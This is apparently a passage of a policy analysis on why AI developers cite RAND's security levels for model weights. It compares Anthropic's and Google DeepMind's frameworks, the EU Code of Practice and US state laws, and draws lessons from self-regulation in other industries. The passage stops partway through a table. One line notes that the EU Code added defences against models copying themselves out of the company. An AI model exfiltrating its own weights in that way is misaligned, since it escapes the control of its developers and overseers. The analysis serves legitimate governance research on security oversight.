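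Imitation among AI developers is easier to see in their safety frameworks as a whole than in their use of RAND's security levels. METR (2024) compared the three policies that existed before the Seoul summit, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three covered capability thresholds, protection of the weights, safeguards on deployment and conditions for halting development. They also included plans to explore oversight by boards or third parties. After METR first published the comparison in August 2024, companies that had promised a framework at Seoul could look up what one normally contained.

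Williams and Freund wrote that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They didn't name the companies or say which parts those companies copied, but the remark is the most direct evidence of imitation in this field.

The later companies seem to have copied the outline much more than the security section. Anthropic's ASLs defined security by type of attacker, and most later frameworks don't. G42 has numbered security levels, which Anthropic may have influenced, but it wrote its own definitions. Imitation therefore helps explain why a developer has a framework with a passage on weight security, but it does much less to explain why that passage would cite RAND.

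The use of RAND's levels still looks like the early stage of the hospital programmes. Google and Anthropic each took only the parts that suited them. Both already had their own scales, so they didn't need RAND's just to fill the security section.

If the levels spread as the hospital programmes did, later adopters will probably adopt them unchanged, because the standard form earns approval. A new framework that promised plain "SL3" would then be easier to understand than Google's "Security Level 2+", but weaker evidence of careful thought.

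But tailoring may be less reassuring in security than it was in hospitals. A hospital that adapted its quality programme could expect to benefit from fewer errors. A developer bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it can tailor a security level to save money or avoid slowing its researchers. Google's half step, which leaves out SL3's most disruptive controls, may be an example.

### Who copied whom

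Google recommended SL4 to the whole field a year before Anthropic did. According to Williams and Freund, "RAND SL4" replaced the ASL-4 security standard in Anthropic's old policy. Anthropic may have followed Google, which would reverse the usual direction of copying between frameworks. Neither company has said so, and both could have chosen SL4 independently, since it is RAND's first level aimed at state operations.

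Google DeepMind credits a "broader conversation" with informing its 2026 framework, which it identifies in the opening footnote with links to policy pages from Anthropic and OpenAI, METR's collection of common elements, British government guidance and the publications of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The footnote doesn't include RAND, which Google cites separately for the security levels. This suggests that Google looked to other developers for the general design and to RAND for a way to rank security.

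The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy tested whether other companies would weaken their commitments too, as Williams and Freund feared. Less than two months later, Google published the next version of its own policy, which recommended stronger security against misuse. Google does not appear to have followed Anthropic, though it is only one company and may have settled the change before Anthropic announced the rewrite.

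Companies could also copy their rivals' actual security measures, and the clauses about matching rivals in both companies' policies allow for this. Such imitation could affect spending, but only if companies can find out what their rivals have built.

### How much of the scale came from the developers

The normative route raises the awkward question of whether RAND's scale came from outside the industry at all. RAND gives the following breakdown of the 32 experts it interviewed.

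| Experts | Number |
|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations | 4 |
| Government national security staff who specialise in information security | 6 |
| Prominent information security experts from industry | 6 |
| Insider threat experts | 2 |

Current and former staff of frontier organisations therefore made up 18 of the 32, or 56%.

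The experts influenced the levels by scoring the feasibility of attacks from 1 to 5, although most commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND's researchers showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections and then held workshops to discuss the scores in person. The final scores were a rough "center of mass" of opinion, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

The researchers then used the scores to sort security measures into levels. They put each measure against a particular attack into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Afterward, they adjusted the lists and looked for compromises where the experts' advice conflicted.

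Company staff could have used this process to make the levels cheaper to meet. If they had persuaded RAND that criminals couldn't carry out some attack, the defence against it could have moved from SL3 to SL4. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone tried this, and the researchers disregarded scores that contradicted documented attacks. That safeguard would have been weakest for attacks by states, because much of the evidence about them is secret.

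RAND relied on the interviews particularly for its benchmarks and recommendations. If developers like the scale because their own profession helped to write it, Google's refusal to be bound by the benchmarks is rather odd. Perhaps taking part made the scale familiar to security staff without making their employers more willing to accept a list of controls.

RAND still controlled the questions and the conclusions, and its government interviewees knew things about state attackers that most company staff don't. The result is closer to the industry's own opinion on security, checked and edited by outsiders, than to a fully independent standard, so a developer that cites RAND for its independence is partly citing its own colleagues. RAND and the developers also influenced each other. RAND cited Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's beta framework as reasons why developers and policymakers needed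 a shared understanding of security, and developers then used RAND's scale in later frameworks.

### People who link RAND and the developers

RAND's report thanks 18 experts by name, without listing their employers, and mentions others who preferred not to be named. One of the named experts is Jason Clinton, whom VentureBeat had interviewed a few months earlier as Anthropic's security chief. Anthropic therefore had a senior employee who knew RAND's work before the final report came out, yet its policy still used its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs) a year later, so knowing about RAND's scale was not enough to make the company adopt it.

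Holden Karnofsky is a more direct link between RAND's report and Anthropic. He led the rewrite that brought "RAND SL4" into Anthropic's policy, and two years earlier RAND had thanked him, among others, for contributing to the report's "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking". RAND doesn't specify what he contributed, and many people at Anthropic could have suggested the term, but his familiarity with the report very likely played some part.

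The remaining ties are weak. Dan Lahav, one of the report's six authors, worked at the company Pattern Labs, not at RAND. RAND doesn't name the donors who funded the report, so the report doesn't show that RAND and the developers share a funder.

### Whether the profession spreads words or budgets

A shared profession could spread security vocabulary without changing what any company builds. RAND notes that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has influenced many security professionals, including many of the experts RAND interviewed. People with similar training will often sort attackers in similar ways without copying each other. This may be why Microsoft's description of attackers closely resembles OC3 without citing it. A company that later replaced such a description with "SL3" would change very little.

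The security profession might also supply developers with people who want to spend more on security and can argue for it. RAND listed urgent priorities for frontier developers, such as storing model weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access to them and running programmes against insider threats. It judged most of these feasible within about a year, but found that developers had not yet fully implemented them. A security chief can use the list to show the colleagues who control budgets and researchers' access that outside experts recommend the same measures. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's work on jailbreaks shows why this might matter, since that work also needed help from teams with other priorities.

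Security chiefs such as Clinton were already working hard to protect model weights before RAND's report came out, so when a company cites RAND and builds strong security, its security staff may be the cause of both. Suppose a chief would win 60% of arguments over a costly control without the report and 70% with it. Of every seven such controls the company built, it would have built six without the report. An outsider who saw all seven, along with a citation of RAND, could easily give the report far too much credit.

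The profession's influence on spending should be strongest where its members agree. RAND's experts gave fairly similar scores for ordinary digital attacks, but their scores varied widely for physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers and the recruitment of staff as spies. But they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and deserved significant effort. Two years later, Google added insider defences to its recommended security for misuse. The profession's influence explains that timing fairly well, although a company could also have become worried about insiders after an incident of its own.

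Adoption of confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them, would be stronger evidence. RAND considered it harder to implement than the other urgent priorities, but found "a strong consensus in industry" behind it. A developer that installs it for all its frontier models probably has security staff with enough influence to get expensive measures approved.

Shared training could also hold spending down. RAND found that even some senior security experts didn't know about certain attack tools, or thought them infeasible, particularly the tools of well-resourced states. A security chief who thinks an attack is impossible won't ask for money to stop it. Security professionals who push a company towards SL3 could therefore still underestimate the need for SL4.

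## Making security readable to regulators

Officials also read safety frameworks, and they may one day require what companies now promise voluntarily. DiMaggio and Powell describe this kind of pressure as coercive. It comes from the law and from organisations that a company depends on, and it makes companies more alike. A developer that expects such pressure might adopt RAND's levels because officials can understand them, or because it hopes that future rules will require security it already has.

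### What officials can see

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that a government needs "legibility" before it can act on the people and places it governs. Officials must be able to describe something before they can tax or regulate it, so states replaced local customs with simple standards such as permanent surnames, uniform weights and land registers. This simplification could do damage. German foresters measured a forest by the timber it would yield, then planted single species in straight rows that were easy to count. The first of these forests did well, but many later ones grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil fertile.

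RAND's levels make a company's security legible in Scott's sense. An official can understand that a developer's network should stop a criminal gang without understanding how the network works. RAND intended its 2024 report to give developers and policymakers a "shared language", and mentioned safety frameworks as one place to use it.

But a category can be easy to write into a rule and still hard to inspect. A law can require SL3 in one line, but an inspector who visits a data centre can't see whether it meets that level. The inspector can see whether the weights are encrypted and who holds the keys, and neither fact shows which attackers would fail. If companies respond as the foresters did, they will build the protections that inspectors count and neglect the others.

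### How "RAND SL3" dropped out of the European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but doesn't define adequate. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, but signing isn't proof.

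For a few months the drafters planned to use RAND's scale. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) committed signatories to security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark", and encouraged SL4 or above for companies that expected states to attack them. The drafters said that respondents had asked for more concrete requirements, and that they expected feedback on the level they had chosen. The benchmark is the more demanding layer of RAND's scale, the list of controls that Google DeepMind later declined to adopt.

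The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from a civil society project on digital policy. It seems to have kept SL3 but moved from the benchmark to the goal. The evidence is indirect and comes from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers. METR based its first version on the third draft and had the imaginary developer promise to "meet at least the RAND SL3 security goal".

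In its security commitment, the final Code, dated 10 July 2025, has each signatory define its own "Security Goal" rather than meet a set RAND level. The goal must specify the attackers the company's defences should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects, given what its models can do or soon will. Under the reporting rules, when a company explains to the EU's AI Office how its security meets the goal, it must also describe how far that security aligns with international standards or other relevant guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as the example.

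RAND's number disappeared, but something very like RAND's structure survived. The Code has a goal that specifies attackers and an appendix of controls that should achieve it. The appendix requires, among other things:

- a register of every place where the company stores weights
- encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in dedicated hardware
- background checks on staff who could get access to unreleased weights
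- limits on how much data can leave through software that touches the weights
- confidential computing "as appropriate"

A signatory can skip a listed control only if it achieves the same objective another way and justifies the substitute to the AI Office. This is stricter than Google's use of RAND's security levels, because Google accepts the goals but doesn't have to explain why a benchmark measure is missing.

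Most of these controls were already in the second draft, so dropping "SL3" changed the requirements less than it might seem. Two other changes probably matter more. The second draft protected unreleased algorithmic insights, which the final appendix doesn't mention. It also called for frequent reviews by an accredited outsider, while the final text requires outside reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate. But the final Code added defences against models copying themselves out of the company, and periodic tests of staff integrity.

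The drafters didn't explain why they removed the level. They also dropped the second draft's references to ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST from the security commitment, so they may have wanted a text that didn't depend on outside documents. Developers may also have objected to SL3.

METR changed its template to match the Code only in part. The August 2025 version has the developer define its security goal in terms of attackers, as the Code requires, and cites RAND's SL3 and SL4 as examples of industry best practice. For particular dangers, where the Code leaves companies free to choose, METR kept RAND's levels. The template still sets SL3 as the goal for a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. For models that speed up AI research, METR lowered its example from "SL4+" to SL3 or higher. By November, METR had added SL4 for models that could run long, sophisticated attack campaigns,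 and "independent assurance" of SL3 for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Whoever makes the choices the Code leaves open still needs a way to rank attackers, and METR found RAND's the most convenient even after the regulator had stopped requiring it.

### Did the rules come first?

If developers adopted the levels to satisfy regulators, their wording should follow the rules or at least anticipate them. The date given below for the second draft is from the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

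| Date | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Compares its own security scale with RAND's |
| 19 December 2024 | EU drafters | Require the RAND SL3 benchmark in the second draft |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommends SL2 for misuse, SL3 and SL4 for AI research |
| 10 July 2025 | EU drafters | Replace SL3 with a goal that each company defines |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Moves RAND's name into the notes |
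| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Recommends "RAND SL4" to the whole industry |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers |

Google is the clearest example of a company that used RAND's levels before the EU's drafters specified a level. Magic may be another, since its policy dates from 2024, though Magic doesn't name a level in it.

Google could still have been anticipating regulation in May 2024. EU legislators had already agreed on the AI Act, and a US executive order from October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights. But OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft faced the same prospect of regulation and didn't cite RAND. Anticipation is also hard to test as an explanation, because AI developers always have some new rule to expect.

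The levels Google chose are a better test than the dates. In February 2025 Google recommended SL2 for misuse, less than seven weeks after the drafters had proposed SL3 for every model the Code would cover. A company that wanted to look compliant would have chosen SL3. Google may have hoped to persuade the drafters to ask for less, and they did drop the number five months later, but this is speculation.

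Regulatory pressure is a much more plausible explanation for the April 2026 change. Google's "Security Level 2+" covers much the same attackers as the Code's Security Goal, which must include "non-state external threats" and "insider threats". The Code's second draft had also called the external attackers "well-resourced", as Google does. Google had signed the Code, and made the change less than four months before enforcement was due to start. Given the similarity, the Code probably had some influence, although security professionals had been worried about insiders for years. If it did, it changed which attackers Google's recommendation covers, while Google kept its RAND-based numbering.

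Other companies' frameworks suggest that the Code didn't strongly affect public wording. OpenAI and Amazon signed it and Meta refused, but none of the three specified an attacker in the framework passages that METR quoted in December 2025. This may be because the Code requires a company to describe its Security Goal in a report to the AI Office that the public may not see, so a developer can give the regulator details that it leaves out of its public framework.

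Anthropic's recommendation of "RAND SL4" makes the most sense as a message to governments. Only they could impose SL4 on every developer, and they would need a term that no developer owned. This would explain why Anthropic kept using its own term, "ASL-3", for its own plans. However, Anthropic's Jack Clark did not mention the levels when he testified to Congress eight months earlier, which weakens this explanation.

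### American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (quoted in METR's November template). SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by accurately describing weak security and then providing it.

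The law could still turn a citation of RAND into an obligation, because a company has to do what its framework describes. California's attorney general could test the claim "we meet SL3" much more easily than "generally aligned with SL3." Companies therefore have an incentive to be vague unless the law also requires detail.

New York's RAISE Act works similarly. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Neither state's law requires developers to meet a particular RAND security level.

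Two federal proposals from November 2026 would go further. Amodei's principles for legislation include audits and evaluators inside the companies. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If it did, it would have to decide which attackers each model must withstand, and RAND's levels would be an obvious place to start.

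### When a fine is large enough

A fine, much like the embarrassment of an exposed shortfall, changes spending only if the expected loss is greater than the cost of the missing security. Let *C* be that cost, beyond what the developer would have spent anyway, *F* the fine, and *q* the chance that a regulator finds and punishes the shortfall. A developer that cares only about money builds the security when *C* < *qF*, or equivalently *q* > *C*/*F*.

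Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

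Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would have to spend $200 million to reach a level. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion. The security is worth building if *q* is above 200/1,500, or about 13%.

That is harder to reach than it sounds, because *q* combines several chances. The regulator has to examine the company's security, find the shortfall, and then impose a fine instead of asking for repairs. If each step has a 50% chance, *q* is 12.5%, which is slightly too low. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine. If the likely fine were $500 million, *q* would have to exceed 40%.

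However, the Commission can also recall a model, and if a recall would cost the company $5 billion, a 4% chance of one would be enough. The company also gets some benefit from protecting its own secrets. If security that costs $350 million is worth $150 million to the company anyway, only the remaining $200 million counts towards *C*.

The American fines are much smaller. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if California were certain to punish a violation, a single fine would justify at most $1 million of extra security. These laws can still help by exposing a company to embarrassment or by giving investors and customers information about its security, but they won't give it enough financial reason to reach SL4.

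In Europe, *q* is more likely to be the weak link. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the experts who led the drafting praised the AI Office's staff but called for many more of them, with 100 in its AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, so a unit of 100 would have roughly 7 to 20 people for each. Those people would also have to assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and few of them would know how to break into a data centre. The drafters warned that the Act's training-compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

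### When company practice becomes the law

*The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) describes how organizations can also influence the rules that govern them. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to prove that they complied. Personnel professionals promoted internal grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits, at first with little support from court decisions. Employers adopted the procedures, and courts gradually came to accept them as evidence of fair treatment. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had a complaint procedure the employee hadn't used.

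Edelman and her colleagues called such law endogenous, because the organisations it regulates help determine what it means. A procedure that organisations first adopted as a gesture of compliance came to give them a legal advantage, whether or not it reduced discrimination.

The term "adequate" cybersecurity also leaves developers room to influence how regulators interpret it. If most large developers publish frameworks that recommend something like Google's "Security Level 2+" for dangerous models, a regulator may come to treat that level as what a responsible company provides. SB 53 makes this more likely by referring to industry consensus. The EU Code also lets each company define the Security Goal against which the AI Office will judge it, so a developer can avoid having to defend against state attackers by leaving them out of its goal, unless the AI Office objects.

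RAND's scale has already followed part of this path. More than half of the experts RAND interviewed had worked at frontier organisations, and within seven months of RAND's final report, European drafters had put its SL3 benchmark into a proposed rule. But the final Code dropped the level, and SL3 was stricter than what Google recommended for misuse. The case differs from that of the grievance procedures because the industry's experts had helped write a standard that the companies were reluctant to meet.

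The Code contains some protection against the standard becoming whatever companies already do. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. But the AI Office can only apply that definition if it knows what best practice is, and developers keep most of their security secret.

### Who would check

RAND's researchers have proposed ways to do the checking. Mitch and colleagues outline three compliance regimes and a fourth option without one.

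| Approach | Who runs it | What inspection includes | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the US Commerce Department | Audits, in-person inspections, government penetration tests, quarterly risk reports, whistleblower reports | Graduated penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency | Vulnerability scans, periodic audits by an outside assessor, incident reports | Suspension or loss of authorisation |
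| Industry certification | An industry consortium | Vulnerability scans, periodic audits by an outside assessor, incident reports | Suspension or loss of the certificate, public disclosure |
| Self-regulation with government help | The companies | No required inspection, but developers could get government penetration testing | None |

Only the government-enforced regime would have officials try to break in, which is the most direct test of a security goal defined by which attackers a developer must stop. A vulnerability scan finds known weaknesses in software, but it can't show whether a foreign agency could recruit an engineer.

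Mitch and colleagues expect the government-enforced regime to achieve the most security and impose the heaviest burden. It is also the only one whose outline includes goals for protecting against nation-states. They expect voluntary regimes to set lower requirements, because strict ones would deter companies from joining. They see an advantage in industry certification, since developers might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped write them.

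Different kinds of inspection would therefore produce different values of *q* at each level. The costs and chances below are invented, and the fine is the $1.5 billion from the earlier example. Each row's cost is in addition to the cost of the row above.

| Security | Extra cost | Chance that a shortfall leads to a fine | Expected fine | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic listed controls, such as encryption | $50 million | 40% | $600 million | Yes |
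| Defences that stop criminal gangs and insiders | $200 million | 15% | $225 million | Yes, narrowly |
| Defences that stop routine operations by leading states | $1 billion | 5% | $75 million | No |

The developer stops after the second row, even if it has promised SL4 in its framework. A larger fine wouldn't help much, because at a 5% chance of punishment the fine would have to exceed $20 billion to justify the last row. Better inspection would help more. With the original fine, the chance of punishment would have to rise above 67%, which probably requires testers who can imitate a state attacker.

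If regulation drives spending, developers can be expected to build only to the lowest level that inspectors check, whatever level their frameworks mention. Companies that signed the European Code should soon all have registers of their weights, strong encryption and background checks. Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight servers, which RAND lists at SL4, should remain rare until inspectors check for it. A developer that paid for such hardware before inspectors could ask to see it would have had a reason other than regulation.

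## What outside standards changed in other industries

Companies in other industries adopted outside standards long before AI developers did, and a few left good enough records for researchers to compare their promises with their conduct. The results are mixed. The American chemical industry's best-known programme doesn't seem to have sped up its members' pollution cuts, but factories with an audited environmental certificate may have cut their pollution more than other factories.

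### A code without penalties

The chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion had turned against the industry, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But a board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members set their own pollution targets and graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

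King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. Members of the programme owned about a third of them. American facilities had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers could measure what companies did as well as what they promised. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year:

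relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A facility improved if this number fell from one year to the next. King and Lenox then compared members with non-members, allowing for differences such as size and how much each company initially polluted.

Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each company only with itself over time. But that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

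The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have reported large cuts after joining. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Similarly, if a developer's security improves after it cites RAND, the improvement may have other causes.

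Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem as adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the companies that most need its good name. A common code can then become what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell good members from bad. RAND's levels don't seem to have attracted the weakest developers so far. Anthropic, which names SL4, had the highest score in SaferAI's 2025 assessment.

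King and Lenox's study measured toxic emissions but not worker safety or preparation for accidents, which the codes also covered. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The statistical models also explained little of the variation between companies.

The result is still some evidence against the idea that embarrassment alone makes companies keep their promises. The chemical association considered shame its most effective tool and held meetings where executives from leading companies could put pressure on the laggards. Holden Karnofsky believes the fear of falling short did work at Anthropic. One possible reason for the difference is that a company can hardly miss a target it sets for itself and can interpret as it likes. RAND's goals are much more definite than the chemical codes, but a phrase like "generally aligned with" makes a commitment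 to them less definite.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. They cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute and judged it highly successful at reducing accident risk. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, regulation reduced competition among them, and a government regulator backed it. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent and informed enough to judge a company properly.

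By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, The Duke Chronicle reported. King has since argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

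### What an audit adds

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment. Outside auditors check a company's management system before the company is certified, but the standard doesn't limit pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, describe its monitoring and penalties as weak, so the standard is a fair test of whether modest checks are enough to change conduct.

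Certification seems to have improved facilities' environmental performance in the United States. *Covenants with weak swords* finds that, among more than 3,000 facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution, those with a certificate reduced their emissions more than those without. In a companion article on nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) estimated that certified facilities also obeyed the law better than they would have without a certificate. Both analyses allowed for a facility's past record and tried to correct for facilities choosing whether to join. That correction is the main weakness, because a capable manager might both get a certificate and cut pollution without the certificate causing the cut.

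The contrast between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care suggests that audits matter, but the programmes also differed in other ways. A chemical company had to accept Responsible Care to stay in its trade association, while a company could seek an ISO 14001 certificate for a single plant that was ready for it.

Later research on ISO 14001 found that certified plants that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than uncertified plants, while those that had implemented it badly did not. The good implementers may have been better run in general, so the comparison doesn't prove that the standard made them cleaner. Certified plants as a group showed no significant advantage, which is hard to reconcile with Potoski and Prakash's result. Other research on the standard has also had mixed results.

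*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) offers an explanation for such differences. It found that Chinese firms with ISO certificates chose how closely to comply depending on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from customers, and what the firms were capable of. Customers therefore did some of the checking that auditors had not. A frontier developer can't count on the same pressure from its customers, except perhaps from governments and the cloud companies that host its weights.

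### Buybacks that companies announced and didn't make

Share buybacks are a rare case where outsiders can measure a broken promise exactly. When a company's board approves a plan to buy back a certain number of shares, investors usually push up the price. The company can then buy all, some or none of those shares.

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied data from 1985 to 1991 on 412 large and medium-sized American companies, a period when buyback plans were spreading fast. They measured how much of its plan each company carried out every year. They also rated the chief executive's power over the board, based on the chief executive's time in office, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned.

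Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their buyback plans. So did companies whose directors also sat on the boards of firms that had left buybacks unfinished. The researchers think directors learned from those other boards that a company could benefit from announcing a buyback without spending the money. Companies that had earlier adopted executive pay plans without using them were also less likely to complete their buybacks.

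The effects were small, however. The average company bought 9% of the available shares each year. A typical increase in the chief executive's power lowered that figure by about 0.4 percentage points. A typical increase in unfinished buybacks at connected companies lowered it by about 0.7 points, or 1.1 points if the chief executive was unusually powerful. These figures follow from the coefficients that Westphal and Zajac report. An unfinished buyback also wasn't necessarily insincere, since the company may have found a better use for its cash.

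Close contact between AI developers can spread good security practices, but the finding about connected boards suggests that developers may also learn that a rival fell short without anyone noticing, and imitate it. Sophisticated audiences don't necessarily prevent this. In Westphal and Zajac's data, companies with more institutional investors carried out, if anything, less of their buyback plans.

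A change in disclosure rules may have helped more. From December 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to report every quarter how many shares they had bought back in each month, though it didn't require them to buy any. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, tracked 365 buyback plans from 2004 for 20 months and found that companies completed 80.3% of the average plan, compared with 62.6% before the rule.

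That comparison is less reliable than it looks because the earlier figure comes from research on plans announced between 1981 and 1995, when markets and taxes were different, and is partly based on less accurate counting methods. Simkovic also left out 91 announcements because the companies' reports were missing or lacked the necessary figures. If none of those companies had bought anything, the average for 2004 would fall to about 64%, and almost all of the improvement would disappear. That assumption is extreme, but companies that ignore a disclosure rule may well be the ones with low purchases to hide.

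If the effect is real, it suggests that regularly publishing a count of completed work could make developers' promises more reliable without a large fine. A developer could report how many of its planned controls it had finished without describing its network. But a network with 80% of its defences might still be easy to enter through the remaining gap, whereas 80% of a buyback is worth roughly 80% of the whole.

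### Hospitals that bought security

Hospitals are closer to AI developers in one respect, since both try to protect valuable data from thieves. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them with 938 data breaches. The study counted how many security technologies, such as encryption and intrusion detection, each hospital used. The median hospital used one in 2005 and four in 2013.

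The researchers could not directly observe whether a hospital took its security seriously, so they used a statistical model with two hidden groups of hospitals, each with its own starting risk of a breach and its own trend over time. They estimated which group each hospital probably belonged to from its history of breaches, and allowed security technology to have a different effect in each group.

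Having more security technology didn't by itself reduce breaches at hospitals. It became effective over time at hospitals that Angst and colleagues called substantive adopters, but not at those they called symbolic adopters. Symbolic adopters tended to be older, smaller and slower to try new technology, and were more often run for profit. Teaching hospitals tended to be substantive adopters, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Angst repeated in Mendoza College of Business' *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* that even substantive adopters needed time to benefit.

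This study's serious problem is that its labels come partly from its outcome. The model sorted hospitals by their breaches, and the researchers then interpreted the worse group as symbolic. A hospital that took security seriously but attracted more thieves could have ended up in that group, and a hospital that never noticed a theft would have looked secure. The researchers also counted breaches generously. When a hospital chain suffered a breach, they counted a breach at every hospital in the chain, which helps explain why they found 515 for 2005–2010 where earlier researchers had found 234.

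Hiring might be a better measure because outsiders can see some of it, though a company can still ignore the excellent people it hires. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) applies the distinction between symbolic and substantive adoption to the security staff that firms hire after a breach.

In the hospital results, as in the other research, installing a security product seems to help only if staff make it part of their daily work. Many of RAND's SL3 measures depend on daily habits, such as limiting staff access to weights, so a developer could buy everything on the list and still get little protection.

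### Following the policy and missing its purpose

A company can also do everything it promised, sincerely and well, without achieving what the promises were meant to achieve. Bromley and Powell argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that this gap between means and ends has become more common and more important than the gap between policy and practice. They expect it where nobody can easily tell whether an activity achieves its purpose. Organisations in that position monitor themselves more and more, become more complicated internally, reform themselves constantly, and often divert resources from their main goals.

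The same could easily happen with weight security. A developer might hire staff to document its controls, revise its framework every few months and pass each inspection, while its best engineers prepare evidence for auditors instead of looking for intruders. Frequent revisions don't prove that this is happening, since a developer may also revise its framework because it has learned something.

Suppose a developer could lose its weights through its network, a supplier or an employee, and that the chances of each in a given year are *a*, *b* and *c*, independent of one another. Its required controls cover only the network. The chance that at least one attack succeeds that year is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*).

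| Situation | Network | Supplier | Employee | Chance of losing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 20% | 10% | 15% | 39% |
| After the controls | 2% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| After attackers turn to employees | 2% | 10% | 25% | 34% |

The developer has cut the risk to its network by 90%, and an auditor would correctly confirm that it installed every control. But its overall risk has fallen by only about a third, and most of that reduction will disappear once attackers adapt. RAND's benchmarks also cover suppliers and insiders, so they are less likely to leave such an obvious gap.

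Checking that a company has followed its policy can't reveal this kind of failure. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for a similar change in research on corporate responsibility, from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying what the programmes achieve. For AI developers, that means judging their security by tests in which hired attackers try to steal the model weights, as well as by their lists of controls.

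### Conditions for real change

Several conditions seem to determine whether a standard changes conduct or only documents. Each corresponds to one or more of the possible reasons for citing RAND.

| Condition | Where it seems to have mattered | Reason for citing RAND that could supply it | Why it might work differently for AI developers |
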